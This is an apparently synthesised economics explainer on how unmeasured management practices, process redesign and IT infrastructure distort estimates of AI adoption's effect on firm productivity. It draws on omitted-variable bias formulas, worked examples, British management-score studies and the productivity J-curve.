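# Management, process redesign and IT infrastructure as unobserved factors in estimates of AI's effects

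## The problem of reading AI's effect from firms that chose it

Economists often estimate the effect of artificial intelligence (AI) on business by comparing firms that use it with firms that do not. The comparison is hard to interpret because managers choose whether to adopt AI, and firms that adopt it tend to differ from the rest in how they are managed, how they organise their work and what computer systems they already own. These differences also affect productivity, so when researchers have no data on them, the estimated effect of AI can include their effects.

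Researchers measure AI adoption, meaning a firm's use of AI in its work, from surveys or from records of spending, hiring and software use. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. Official figures reported in The Next Web's *UK businesses have tripled their AI adoption* (2026) put the share among British firms with ten or more employees at 35%, up from 12% in 2023. Bonney and colleagues also found that firms with better performance used AI more broadly, but this correlation does not show that AI improved their performance.

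Calvino and Fontanelli (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, complementary assets and productivity*, used a national survey of technology use in France in 2018, before the boom in generative AI. Firms that used AI produced an average of €70,000 of value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services) per worker, compared with €64,000 for firms that did not use it. AI may have made its users more productive. Or they may have been more productive already, and bought AI because they were the sort of firms that buy new technology and know how to use it.

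British data give some sign of such a head start. *More than just plug and play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) linked firms' answers about AI in 2023 to records of the same firms from 2020. Firms using AI in 2023 had averaged £268,800 in labour productivity per worker in 2020, against £193,500 for firms that thought AI applicable to their business but had not adopted it. ChatGPT appeared only in late 2022, so it and later chatbots cannot have caused a gap in 2020. The evidence is weak, however, because the standard deviation among the AI users was £1.6 million, about six times their average, and a few extreme firms could have produced the whole difference.

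### Management, processes and IT

Structured management practices are formal routines for monitoring performance, setting targets, solving problems, and promoting or rewarding staff. Britain's Office for National Statistics (ONS) asks firms about these routines and averages their answers into a management score between 0 and 1. In *Management Practices and the Adoption of Technology and Artificial Intelligence in UK Firms* (ONS, 2025), a firm scores 0 if it ignores recurring problems, tracks nothing, sets no targets and promotes people for reasons other than merit, and 1 if it continually reviews its processes, trains its employees and promotes on merit.

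It is easy to see how such routines might help with AI. Poquiz and Nguyen (2026), in *Why AI is not just ‘plug and play’ for businesses*, suggest that a firm which tracks its own performance already knows how to collect and use data, and that agreed targets help departments coordinate when a new tool cuts across their work. But the routines also go with higher productivity in their own right. ONS found that the top quarter of firms by management score had 36 log points more turnover per worker than the bottom quarter, and still 32 after allowing for the technologies each firm used. (A log point is a hundredth of a natural logarithm. For small gaps it is close to 1%; 36 log points come to 43%.)

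Process redesign means changing the order, division and control of work, rather than adding a tool to existing work. An insurer might give its claims handlers an AI program to summarise documents and change nothing else, so each claim still waits in the same queue for the same signatures. A competitor might use the same program to sort claims on arrival, let handlers settle simple ones immediately, and require signatures only for hard ones. Both would answer yes to a survey question about whether they use AI, so the answer would not show which one had redesigned its process.

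In manufacturing, a plant's inherited design also matters. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contrasts factories that produce for stock, and so depend on forecasts and inventories, with factories that produce to order, hold little stock and rely on workers to deal with surprises. A prediction tool is more obviously useful in the first kind of factory.

IT infrastructure covers a firm's computers, cloud services, software and organised data, apart from AI. Calvino and Fontanelli's measures include fast broadband, online selling, and software for managing customer relations and planning a firm's resources. Systems like these store much of the data that AI works on. Coyle and colleagues found that 93% of British AI users also used cloud computing, while only 11% of cloud users used AI. Comparing AI users with other firms therefore partly means comparing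 more digital firms with less digital ones. McElheran and colleagues warn that researchers can easily credit AI with the results of a wider digital overhaul.

Good data on AI use do not solve this problem. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025) studied the office assistant Copilot only at large firms that had volunteered as early users, and usage still varied enormously between them. Industry and workers' roles explained some of the variation, but the best predictor of a worker's usage by far was which firm employed them. The researchers suggested that training or managerial practices might be the reason, but they had no means of measuring either.

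### How researchers try to isolate AI

A study of AI's effect on firms must choose a measure of productivity before it chooses a method. Labour productivity is output or value added per worker, and it rises when a firm buys more machines. Total factor productivity (TFP) is the output that labour, capital and other measured inputs don't explain. If two plants have the same staff, machinery and materials and one produces 5% more, its TFP is 5% higher. Good management is not one of the measured inputs, so TFP includes its contribution along with whatever AI adds.

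The most common method is a regression with controls, which estimates how far AI users differ from non-users that resemble them in characteristics such as size, age and industry. Calvino and Fontanelli ran two such regressions on French firms. With controls for industry, region, size and age, AI users were 4.7 log points more productive than non-users. Adding controls for IT skills, broadband, other business software and each firm's 2011 productivity reduced the gap to 2.7 log points, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. They concluded that productive, digital firms select themselves into AI use.

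That reading is natural but uncertain, because the second estimate has a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way and is consistent with both no effect and an effect larger than 4.7 points. The ONS had a related difficulty in Britain. After it controlled for management scores and firm characteristics, users of any advanced technology had 19% more turnover per worker, but AI taken separately showed no significant lead. Firms that use one of these technologies usually use several, so it is hard to separate their effects. Management scores also contain error, so controlling for them removes only part of management's influence.

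Firm fixed effects compare each firm with itself over time. This removes the influence of anything about the firm that stays constant, measured or not, such as its location or a long-settled culture, but not of things that change. *Omitted Variable Bias in Difference-in-Differences Designs* (2026) covers a closely related method, which compares adopters with other firms before and after adoption. There, an omitted factor must meet two conditions to cause bias. It must help explain which firms adopt, and it must help explain how outcomes would have changed without adoption. A capable new manager who reorganises the warehouse and then buys AI meets both conditions.

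An instrumental variable shifts adoption but affects performance only through adoption. In *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues assigned European Union firms the adoption rates of comparable American firms, and estimated that AI raises labour productivity by 4%. This assumes that American adoption reflects how useful AI is in a given line of business, regardless of the quality of any one European firm. The instrument would fail if, for example, a worldwide boom in an industry raised both American adoption and European productivity.

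Even with a sound instrument, the estimate applies only to marginal adopters, the firms whose adoption depends on the instrument. McElheran and colleagues, whose instrument concerns the AI skills available at a plant, therefore do not extend their estimate to digitally advanced factories that would have adopted AI anyway.

### Confounder, complement or consequence

Management, processes and IT can each relate to AI in more than one way, and how a regression should handle each one depends on which relation holds.

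A confounder is a factor that affects both adoption and performance, and so distorts the comparison of adopters with non-adopters. Management is a confounder if good routines lead a firm to try AI and would have made it more productive even without AI. In that case, the researcher wants to hold management constant.

Two things are complements when each raises the return to the other, as the insurer's AI program and redesigned claims process do. Holding a complement constant is not enough to give a single estimate of AI's effect, because the effect differs at each level of the complement.

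Effects can differ this much even when firms did not choose to adopt AI. Imas, in *Who Uses AI (and How)?*, describes a trial in which Otis and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned access to an AI business mentor among 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs. The average effect was zero, but high performers' revenues rose by over 15% while low performers did about 8% worse. Prior performance is not the same as management, and this difference does not by itself establish a complement, for which economists have formal tests.

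A mediator is a change that adopting AI causes and that produces part of AI's effect. Suppose AI adds 4 points to productivity directly and also leads a firm to start tracking its performance, which adds another 6. The full effect is 10 points, but a researcher who holds performance tracking constant will find only 4.

Management can also get worse after adoption. McElheran and colleagues found that older US factories dropped structured management practices after adopting AI, and that this explained roughly half of their loss in TFP. Controlling for management measured after adoption would have left that part of the loss out of AI's estimated effect.

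A correlation cannot show which case applies. *Confounding and collinearity in regression analysis* points out that confounders and mediators are both correlated with the supposed cause and with the outcome, but differ in how they fit into the causal chain. *Common mistakes in biostatistics* adds that telling them apart requires knowledge of the mechanism. Timing also helps to distinguish them. Coyle and colleagues used management scores from 2020 to predict AI use in 2023, so that the scores would mostly predate the AI.

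The French regression is weaker here because, although its productivity control dates from 2011, its measures of IT training and specialists come from the same survey as AI use. If some firms trained their staff because they had bought AI, the controls removed part of AI's effect from the estimate. One factor can also play all of these roles. Good management in 2020, for example, may lead a firm to adopt AI, help it profit from AI, and then change as a result.

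### The size of the error

Suppose for a moment that AI has the same effect in every firm and that the researcher has left out one confounder. Then:

*estimated effect = true effect + effect of the omitted factor × (its average among adopters − its average among other firms)*

The product on the right is the omitted-variable bias. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) traces a special case to Fisher in 1925 and the general result to Cochran in 1938. Econometricians call the regression without the factor "short" and the one with it "long", and the bias is the difference between their estimates of AI's effect. If the equation already contains firm size, the bias depends on the difference in the omitted factor that remains after adjusting for size, as *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) sets out.

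An omitted factor biases the estimate only if it affects productivity and is more common in one group, adopters or non-adopters, than in the other. The bias can be negative. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI productivity and uptake in firms* (2026), American manufacturing plants with higher labour productivity in 2019 were less likely to report AI use by 2021. An estimate that omits whatever made those plants more productive will understate AI's effect.

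When the omitted factor also changes AI's effect, the formula needs another term. Let *b* be AI's effect in a badly managed firm, *c* the extra effect it has in a well-managed one, and *g* what good management adds without AI. Let *s* be the share of well-managed firms among all firms, *a* their share among adopters and *n* their share among non-adopters. Then:

*observed gap = (b + c × s) + c × (a − s) + g × (a − n)*

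The first bracketed part is AI's average effect over all firms. The term *c × (a − s)* arises because the firms that gain most from AI are more likely to adopt it. Cornell Policy Group's *Potential Outcomes Framework* calls this kind of distortion heterogeneous treatment effect bias. The term *g × (a − n)* is omitted-variable bias. The textbook chapter *Unconfoundedness* gives the same three-way split for any comparison of two groups.

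An invented example shows how much this can matter. In this example, half of all firms are well managed. Of these, 40% adopt AI, compared with 10% of the rest. Good management raises productivity by 20 log points. AI raises it by another 10 in well-managed firms and has no effect in the others.

| Type of firm | Share of all firms | Productivity advantage over a badly managed firm without AI |
|---|---|---|
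| Well managed, with AI | 20% | 30 log points |
| Well managed, without AI | 30% | 20 log points |
| Badly managed, with AI | 5% | 0 |
| Badly managed, without AI | 45% | 0 |

Adopters make up 25% of firms, and four in five of them are well managed, so their average advantage is 0.8 × 30 = 24 points. Two in five non-adopters are well managed, so their average advantage is 0.4 × 20 = 8 points. The observed gap is therefore 16 points. By the formula, 10 × 0.5 = 5 of these are AI's average effect over all firms, 10 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 3 arise because firms that gain most are more likely to adopt, and 20 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 8 come from management alone. Taking the whole gap as AI's average effect would overstate that effect more than threefold. The assumed difference in adoption is plausible, since ONS found that 37% of firms in the best-managed tenth had tested or adopted AI in 2023, against 3% in the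 worst-managed tenth.

Better methods would lower the estimate, but by different amounts. A regression that controls perfectly for management but assumes one effect for all firms gives about 7.3. Słoczyński (2020) explains in *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* that such a coefficient is a weighted average of the effect on adopters (here 8) and the effect AI would have on non-adopters (here 4), with the smaller group getting the larger weight. Adopters are a quarter of the firms in the example, so they receive 82% of the weight.

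Firm fixed effects give an estimate of 8, provided nothing else changes. If well-managed firms were also improving by 5 points over the same years for reasons unrelated to AI, the estimate would rise to 10. An instrumental variable could give anything from 0 to 10, depending on which firms it led to adopt AI. Only a lottery that assigned AI to firms regardless of management would be expected to give 5.

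Several of these figures are correct but measure different effects. AI added an average of 8 points at the firms that adopted it, but would add an average of 5 if every firm had it and management stayed the same.

### Three views of the omission

Researchers disagree about how leaving out management, process redesign and IT infrastructure mainly affects estimates from real firms. Some think it inflates AI's effect, because better-run and better-equipped firms adopt first and would have outperformed the others anyway. Others think it hides AI's effect, because firms pay for training and reorganisation before the gains appear, although *Scarce Inputs and the Growth of Innovative Firms* (2026) cautions that a weak start does not guarantee later gains. A third group thinks there is no single effect to inflate or hide, because AI and organisation produce gains only together, so researchers have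 to specify which kind of firm an estimate applies to. In the example, the effect is 10 points in the well-managed firms and zero in the rest.

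## First view: better-run firms adopt first

The first view is that well-managed firms tend to adopt AI earlier. Managers who track performance, set targets and keep their computer systems up to date tend to hear of a new tool early, see where it might help, and have the money to afford a failed trial. If the same habits had already made their firms more productive, much of the productivity gap between AI users and non-users would remain even if every user stopped using AI. Economists had the same argument about computers, and the view that computers explained the whole gap held up poorly.

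### Pencils and factory machines

In 1993 Alan Krueger reported that American workers who used a computer on the job earned 10 to 15% more than similar workers who did not. Many readers took this premium as the return to computer skills. *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited* (DiNardo and Pischke, 1997) found a similar premium in large German surveys. The same regression also showed premiums of more than 10% for workers who used a pen or pencil, workers who used a telephone, and workers who did their jobs sitting down.

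Giving a bricklayer a pencil would not plausibly raise his pay by a tenth. Pencil users earn more because they tend to hold office jobs and have the abilities those jobs require, which the usual controls for education and experience capture only in part. Computers may still raise pay, but the regression would have produced a premium for computer users even if computers had no effect, so the premium alone is weak evidence that they do.

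Doms, Dunne and Troske (1997), in *Workers, Wages, and Technology*, studied American plants that used automation such as programmable controllers and numerically controlled machines. At any one date, plants with more of these technologies employed better educated workers and paid higher wages. Over time, however, adoption had little connection with upgrading of the workforce, because adopting plants already employed more skilled people beforehand. Comparing plants only after adoption would have meant attributing to the machines an advantage that the plants already had.

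The same argument about AI requires that well-run firms adopt it more often and that adopters were already doing better before they had it. There is plenty of evidence for the first claim, but much less for the second.

### Management scores and AI use in Britain

Coyle and colleagues have the best evidence on timing, because they used management scores from 2020 to predict AI use in 2023. Their main regression covers 1,292 firms and controls for size, age, industry, region and labour productivity. The coefficient on the management score was 0.263, which implies that a firm with the best possible score would be 26 percentage points more likely to use AI than a firm with the worst. But few firms are near either end of the scale, and a difference of one standard deviation (0.163) goes with about 4 points. Roughly a third of the firms used AI, so the management score is a moderate predictor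 of adoption and leaves most of the variation unexplained.

That "roughly a third" is far above the true rate of AI use in 2023 because Coyle and colleagues restricted the sample. They kept only the firms that used AI (9%) and those that considered it applicable but had not tried it (18.5%). They left out the firms that said AI was not applicable to their business (half of those surveyed), those that did not know (14%), and those that had tested AI but were not using it (9%). They reasoned that a firm with no possible use for AI has not really decided against it, so counting it as a non-adopter would make the comparison less clear.

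However, "not applicable" is a manager's opinion. In the same survey, ONS found that firms' most commonly named obstacle to AI was difficulty identifying uses for it, at 39%. A badly run firm may call AI inapplicable because nobody there has looked into it. If so, excluding these firms removes some of those where weak management did most to prevent adoption. When Coyle and colleagues put the "not applicable" firms back, the coefficient fell to 0.206, or about 3 percentage points per standard deviation. But only around 11% of this wider group used AI, so relative to the adoption rate, the difference made by management is more than twice as large as in the restricted sample.

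Management seems to matter most for getting a firm to try AI at all. Adding firms that were testing AI to the group of users raised the coefficient to 0.340. Between users and testers, on the other hand, the score made no detectable difference. ONS did find a difference in whether firms carried out their plans. Of the firms in the best-managed tenth that expected in 2023 to adopt AI the following year, 48% did so, compared with 17% in the second-lowest tenth. (Those figures come from firms that answered two surveys, a group in which well-managed firms are overrepresented.)

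Coyle and colleagues also tested each of the management score's four groups of questions separately. Setting targets clearly predicted AI use, with a coefficient of 0.165. So did tracking key performance indicators, the figures a firm reviews regularly, with a coefficient of 0.219 but a wide margin of error. The coefficients for continuous improvement (0.096) and employment practices (0.083) were not statistically distinguishable from zero.

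Coyle and colleagues suggest that shared indicators give departments common terms for deciding where to use AI, and that targets make clear who has to do what by when. They also suggest that firms that already monitor their staff closely may want AI so they can monitor them more closely.

I would be wrong to read much into the ranking, though.

The differences between the four coefficients are no larger than their margins of error. Firms that track indicators also tend to analyse more data. When Coyle and colleagues controlled for that, the coefficient on indicators dropped to 0.137 and was no longer statistically significant, while the coefficient on targets remained significant. The control is imperfect because it measures data analysis in 2023, which AI may already have changed.

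AI use also differed a little with firm structure. Among firms with several sites, those that let individual sites decide on new products were about 6 percentage points more likely to use AI than equally well-managed firms that made these decisions only at headquarters. Coyle and colleagues do not treat this as causal, since strong competition, for example, could lead a firm both to decentralise and to buy AI.

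### A pencil test for AI

Coyle and colleagues also ran a test similar to the pencil test. They reasoned that if well-managed firms are better at everything, management scores should predict the use of every technology, not only AI. They found that the scores did not predict the use of robots, specialised software or specialised equipment, and predicted cloud computing less than half as strongly as AI. They call this "a powerful check against omitted variable bias."

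The check is weaker than it looks because it depends on the same sample restriction. The table shows the coefficients alongside the share of firms that used each technology. That share is calculated only among firms that used the technology or called it applicable but had not tried it.

| Technology | Share already using it | Coefficient on management score | Coefficient with "not applicable" firms included |
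|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 32% | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Robotics | 40% | −0.02 (not significant) | 0.07 (weakly significant) |
| Cloud computing | 93% | 0.12 | 0.30 |
| Specialised software | 93% | 0.01 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| Specialised equipment | 89% | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.16 |

Among firms that say specialised software applies to their business, 93% use it, which leaves little variation for the management score to predict. When the "not applicable" firms are added back, the score predicts use of all five technologies, and the relationship is stronger, in percentage points, for software and cloud computing than for AI. ONS found similarly in the full 2023 survey that higher scores were associated with greater use of every technology on the list, after controlling for size, age, industry and region.

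Robotics is the exception that deserves some weight. Only 40% of the firms in that comparison used robots, so there was plenty of room for management to make a difference, but it had no detectable effect. This is evidence that management matters more for AI than for robotics. However, it covers only one technology, in a country with unusually few industrial robots, and Coyle and colleagues suggest that national conditions may hold back robots however well a firm is managed.

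Differences in maturity also complicate the comparison between cloud computing and AI. Cloud computing has been on sale for two decades, and suppliers have had time to make it cheap and easy to use. AI in 2023 was new, and firms had to work out what to do with it. Good management may help firms adopt any technology at that stage. A survey in 2003 might have found that management predicted the adoption of cloud computing, which was then new, but not of fax machines, which were already well established.

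Maturity also limits what the check could prove, even if the contrast between technologies were perfect. Suppose some firms have an ambitious chief executive who likes to adopt new technology early. This would raise the firm's management score, its sales and its chance of using AI in 2023, but would not affect whether it owned accounting software, since nearly all firms do. The omitted factor would bias the estimate of AI's effect, and the check would not reveal it.

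The wider sample is a more natural fit for the first view, and its result resembles the pencil result. Well-managed firms have more of most things, including AI.

### The same pattern elsewhere

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) cites ONS figures showing that 20% of British firms in the best-managed tenth used AI in 2023, compared with 2% in the worst-managed tenth. Some of this gap reflects firm size and industry. For a firm with average characteristics, ONS predicted adoption of 2% at the 10th percentile of management scores, 8% at the median and 10% at the 90th. Most of the increase comes in the lower half of the scale, which suggests that having some basic routines matters more than having excellent ones.

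These figures describe early adopters. Now that about 35% of British firms use AI, at least seven in ten of those firms must come from outside the best-managed tenth, even if every firm in that tenth has adopted it. Whether a firm uses AI should therefore be a weaker sign of good management than it was in 2023, and how much it uses AI may be a better one. ONS found that in June 2026 only 10% of firms using AI described their use as extensive, and only 15% said that more than half of their employees used it in daily work. If well-managed firms are now the ones that get beyond occasional use, the bias moves from studies of whether firms adopt AI to studies of how much they use it.

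Bick and colleagues compared countries' average management scores, taken from interviews with manufacturers in 2013 and 2014, with the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services in 2025. Across nine countries the correlation was 0.83. The scores predate the AI by a decade, so AI use cannot have caused them. But with only nine countries, a correlation of 0.83 is compatible with a true value as low as about 0.4. Richer countries also adopt more AI, and they differ from poorer ones in many ways besides management.

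Their early 2026 survey of workers in the United States and six European countries is more informative. Employees reported whether their employer linked rewards to individual performance, promoted people for performance rather than length of service, and acted on persistently poor work. Workers whose employers scored one standard deviation higher on these three questions were 9.6 percentage points more likely to use generative AI at work. The relationship also held within countries and among workers with similar characteristics in similar firms.

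Bick and colleagues then examined why AI use was higher at better-managed firms. Firms with higher management scores were more likely to encourage staff to use AI and to provide the tools. Among workers whose employer provided neither tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not encouraged. Once the regression included encouragement, tools and training, management scores no longer predicted AI use.

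Management may still matter, because it may affect adoption through encouragement. Bick and colleagues leave open whether management causes the encouragement or both come from some deeper trait of the organisation. Either explanation is consistent with the first view, since a firm that pushes its staff to take up AI probably pushes them to take up other improvements too. One weakness is that the same person reported on the employer and on their own AI use, so employees who think well of their firm may have given more positive answers throughout.

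Evidence on large American companies comes from OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares listed companies that bought ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for organisations, with those that did not. Three of the five researchers work for OpenAI and the other two were its paid contractors. OpenAI has an interest in showing that strong firms choose its product, and outsiders cannot check its customer records, but the financial data come from a standard commercial database.

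In 2024 the median customer had revenue of $2.3 billion and 2,934 employees, while the median non-customer had $210 million and 424. Among companies of similar size in similar industries, those with higher revenue per employee in the previous year were more likely to become customers. Companies that had accumulated more spending per employee on selling, general and administrative costs by 2021 were also more likely to do so. Economists use this accumulated spending as a rough proxy for organisation capital, the lasting value of a firm's own routines and know-how. Its association with becoming a customer halved and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded technology and other research-heavy sectors.

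The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. To protect commercial information, OpenAI included only a random sample of its publicly listed customers but all the non-customers, which shrinks every difference in the probability of adoption. The non-customers may also use AI from another supplier. Still, a study that compared ChatGPT Enterprise customers with other listed companies without any adjustment would be comparing big, research-intensive companies with small ones.

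American factories only partly fit this pattern. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a compulsory Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 manufacturing plants, 22.8% of which reported any AI use by 2021. Larger plants and plants with structured management of production were more likely to use it. Newer IT, such as cloud computing and predictive analytics (software that forecasts from past data), was also associated with AI use, but older on-site systems and simple descriptive reporting were not. Controlling for a plant's total stock of computers could therefore miss the differences in IT that distinguish adopters.

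### The conflict over personnel practices

The studies disagree about how one component of management, personnel practices, relates to AI use. In the worker survey by Bick and colleagues, rewarding and promoting people on performance is associated with more AI use. In American plants, structured personnel practices are associated with less. In Britain, the 2020 employment practices score has no significant relationship with AI use in 2023.

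Part of the explanation may be that the studies concern different decisions. An office worker can use a chatbot without asking anyone, and a bonus for good results gives them a reason to. A machine operator does not decide whether the plant installs a camera system that spots defects. The plant survey also describes 2021, while the worker survey describes 2026.

Another likely reason is that the studies held different things constant. Bick and colleagues asked only about personnel management. Firms that are good at this also tend to be good at setting targets and monitoring performance, so the three questions probably stand in for management in general. In the British data, using 2023 scores, Coyle and colleagues found no significant link between employment practices and AI use when they looked at those practices alone. When they entered all four components together, the coefficient on employment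 practices became significantly negative, at −0.075, while the other three were positive. This means that among firms with equally good targets, indicators and improvement routines, those with more formal personnel practices used AI slightly less.

Controlling for personnel practices alone would therefore remove some of management's influence from an estimate of AI's effect in one dataset, but could make the bias worse in another.

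### How big was the head start?

The main reply to the first view is that adopters do not seem to have been more productive beforehand. In Coyle and colleagues' regressions, a firm's turnover per worker in 2020 did not predict whether it used AI in 2023. The estimate was slightly negative and fairly precise. A firm with twice the turnover per worker of a similar firm was between 3 percentage points less likely and 1 point more likely to adopt. Among firms with several sites, the more productive ones were significantly less likely to adopt. British AI users had a large raw lead in average productivity in 2020, but it disappears in a regression that compares similar firms and gives less weight to extreme values.

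McElheran and colleagues likewise report that prior productivity did not predict AI use in American plants. According to the Technology Policy Institute's summary, the more productive plants adopted AI less.

This objection is strong because it also applies to advantages that management scores don't capture. Adopters might have had better workers, software or locations, but any such advantage should have raised their productivity before they had AI. If adopters and similar non-adopters were equally productive before adoption, it is hard to attribute a later gap between them to earlier advantages.

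The first view could still be right despite this result. The British regressions hold management constant while they test prior productivity, so they could miss a productivity lead that came from better management. Adopters might also have been improving faster than other firms without yet being ahead, or might have gained a capable new manager after 2020. And the result does not hold everywhere, since revenue per employee did predict adoption among the listed American companies.

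In the British sample, firms that used AI in 2023 were already slightly better managed in 2020. Their average management score that year was 0.610, compared with 0.586 for firms that did not use AI in 2023. The difference of 0.024 is about a seventh of a standard deviation.

To turn this into productivity, take the ONS finding that the best-managed quarter of firms had 36 log points more turnover per worker than the worst-managed quarter. If scores follow a bell curve, the averages of those two quarters lie about 2.5 standard deviations apart, or 0.41 on the scale. Each hundredth of a point on the score then goes with about 0.9 log points of turnover per worker, and so:

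*head start from management = 0.024 × (36 ÷ 0.41) ≈ 2 log points*

The raw gap in average labour productivity between the two groups in 2020 was 33 log points, so management explains very little of it.

The lead is this small partly because the sample leaves out firms that called AI inapplicable. Most studies compare users with all other firms. The average lead in that wider comparison can be worked out roughly from the coefficient of 0.206:

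*lead = coefficient × variance of the score ÷ (share using AI × share not using it)*

*lead = 0.206 × 0.163² ÷ (0.11 × 0.89) ≈ 0.056*

A lead of 0.056 corresponds to about 5 log points of turnover per worker. The true figure is probably a little lower, because the same formula gives 0.032 for the narrower sample, where the actual figure is 0.024. However, errors in the management scores push the estimate down, because they make the relationship between management and productivity look weaker than it is.

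A head start of 2 to 5 log points is far too small to explain the largest gaps between AI users and other firms. But the effects that economists attribute to AI are often small too. French AI users led similar firms by 4.7 log points before Calvino and Fontanelli added further controls, and Aldasoro and colleagues estimate the effect in Europe at 4%. Management could produce a gap of about that size between users and non-users even if AI had no effect.

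## Second view: unmeasured investment hides the gains

The second view is that comparing AI users with other firms makes AI look worse than it is, at least at first. To get much out of a new technology, a firm usually has to train people, put its data in order and reorganise its work. This takes staff time that would otherwise go into things the firm can sell. Accountants record the wages but no new asset, so for a while the firm seems to produce less with the same staff.

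In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argue that economists should expect this mismatch whenever a technology needs a lot of unmeasured investment. Measured productivity is at first lower than true productivity and later higher, a pattern they call the J-curve.

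The omitted-variable formula applies here too, but the sign of the bias changes over time. At first, adopters' staff spend unmeasured time on redesign, which reduces sales and lowers the estimate of AI's effect. Later, the finished process, also unmeasured, raises sales and the estimate. Firm fixed effects do not remove the bias, because the omitted factor changes within each firm.

### An insurer over nine years

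Suppose an insurer has 100 claims staff, who together produce 100 units of output a year. In year 1 it adopts a free AI program that by itself adds 3 units a year. It also moves some staff, who would each have produced 1 unit that year, from claims to redesigning the process. Each person-year of redesign then adds a quarter of a unit to output in each of the next five years, a return of about 8% a year on the lost output.

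| Year | Staff on redesign | Output due to the new process | Measured output | Corrected output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 95 | 103 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 97 | 103 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 103 | 103 |
| 4 to 6 | 0 | 5 | 108 | 103 |
| 7 | 0 | 3 | 106 | 103 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 104 | 103 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 103 | 103 |

The last column adds the value of the redesign work to measured output and subtracts what the new process contributes, which leaves AI's own effect of 3 units every year. But a researcher who compared this insurer with an identical one without AI would estimate −5 in year 1 and 8 in year 5. The estimate for year 3 would be right, but only because the two errors cancel. The average over all nine years would be 3.6, which is too high because it includes the interest on the redesign.

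The figure of 8 is not an error if the insurer redesigned the process only because it had adopted AI. The redesign is then a mediator, and AI's effect includes both the redesign's cost in the first three years and its later gains.

### The growth-accounting equation

National statisticians face the same problem on a larger scale. They calculate TFP growth by subtraction:

*TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share of income × growth of capital) − (labour's share of income × growth of labour)*

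Hidden investment causes two errors in this calculation. Output growth leaves out the processes and skills that firms are building for themselves, which makes TFP growth look too low. Capital growth leaves out the processes and skills that firms have already built and are now using, which makes TFP growth look too high. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) derived the net error in an earlier draft of their paper. For one type of technology, it is:

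*measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = s × h × (k − i)*

Here *s* is recorded spending on the technology as a share of output, and *h* is the hidden investment that accompanies each dollar of that spending. The growth rate of the existing stock of the technology is *k*, and the growth rate of spending on it is *i*. For several technologies, the total error is the sum of the individual errors.

Suppose firms spend 2% of output on software, and each dollar comes with nine dollars of hidden investment. If software spending grows by 8% a year and the stock of software by 5%, measured TFP growth is too low by 0.02 × 9 × 3 = 0.54 percentage points a year. If spending growth later drops to 2% while the stock still grows by 4%, measured TFP growth is too high by 0.36 points.

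The direction of the error in TFP growth depends on whether hidden investment is growing faster than the stock it builds. If both grow at the same rate, the error is zero, however much hidden investment there is. Brynjolfsson and colleagues expect this investment to grow faster than the stock while a technology is spreading and more slowly once the technology is mature.

The equation also assumes that hidden investment rises and falls with recorded spending. That is plausible for a factory that has to reorganise around expensive machines, but less so for AI. One firm may buy chatbot subscriptions and change nothing else, while another may spend a year retraining its staff to use a free program.

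### Lost output is not always investment

Supporters of this view often confuse the claim that statisticians miscount output during adoption with the claim that output really falls.

In the example, the insurer sells less in year 1 but does not produce less, because eight people are building something useful. Suppose instead that all 100 people stay on claims, but the new program confuses them and their mistakes lose 8 units of output. Measured output would again be 95, but the firm would have no new asset. This would be a real loss from adopting AI, and correcting the accounts would not remove it.

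Brynjolfsson and colleagues count adjustment costs, the output that firms lose when they install new equipment quickly, as hidden investment. This is reasonable if the disruption is an unavoidable part of moving to a better process, but less so if the firm bought the wrong tool. The equation does not separate these cases. McElheran and colleagues found that older American factories dropped management routines after adopting AI, which looks more like a real loss than an investment.

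Records of how staff spend their time could help to distinguish hidden investment from confusion, because redesign and training take hours away from ordinary work, while confusion makes each hour of that work less productive. Later sales are weaker evidence, because productivity would also recover as people got over their confusion. However, only hidden investment would later raise it above the level reached with AI alone.

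### Computers over one year and over seven

The best-known evidence for a delayed payoff comes from computers. *Computing Productivity* (Brynjolfsson and Hitt, 2003) used data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. The gains from additional computers were consistent with a normal return on the investment over one-year periods, but computers' contribution to output and productivity was up to five times as large over periods of five to seven years.

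An earlier draft by Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2000), which used about 600 firms, explains the method. A research company surveyed computer equipment at about 25,000 sites and valued each item at market prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitt took the growth of each firm's value added, subtracted the contributions of labour and ordinary capital, and estimated how the remainder varied with the growth of the firm's computer stock. They did this for growth measured over one year, two years, and so on up to seven.

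Computers cost these firms about 1% of value added, so with a normal return, a firm with 10% more computers should produce about 0.1% more. One set of estimates in the draft, which treats the number of workers as a result of the firm's other choices, put the extra output at 0.09% for one-year changes and 0.44% for seven-year changes. Brynjolfsson and Hitt attribute the larger seven-year figure to organisational changes that firms made over several years.

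Errors in counting computers could produce a similar pattern. A firm's actual stock of computers changes less in one year than in seven, so errors make up more of the recorded one-year change and push the one-year estimate closer to zero. The estimate would then rise with the length of the period even if computers had their full effect immediately. These errors may have been large. When Brynjolfsson and Hitt compared their data with a second source for the same firms, the two measures of computer capital had a correlation of only 73%, although part of the disagreement came from different definitions.

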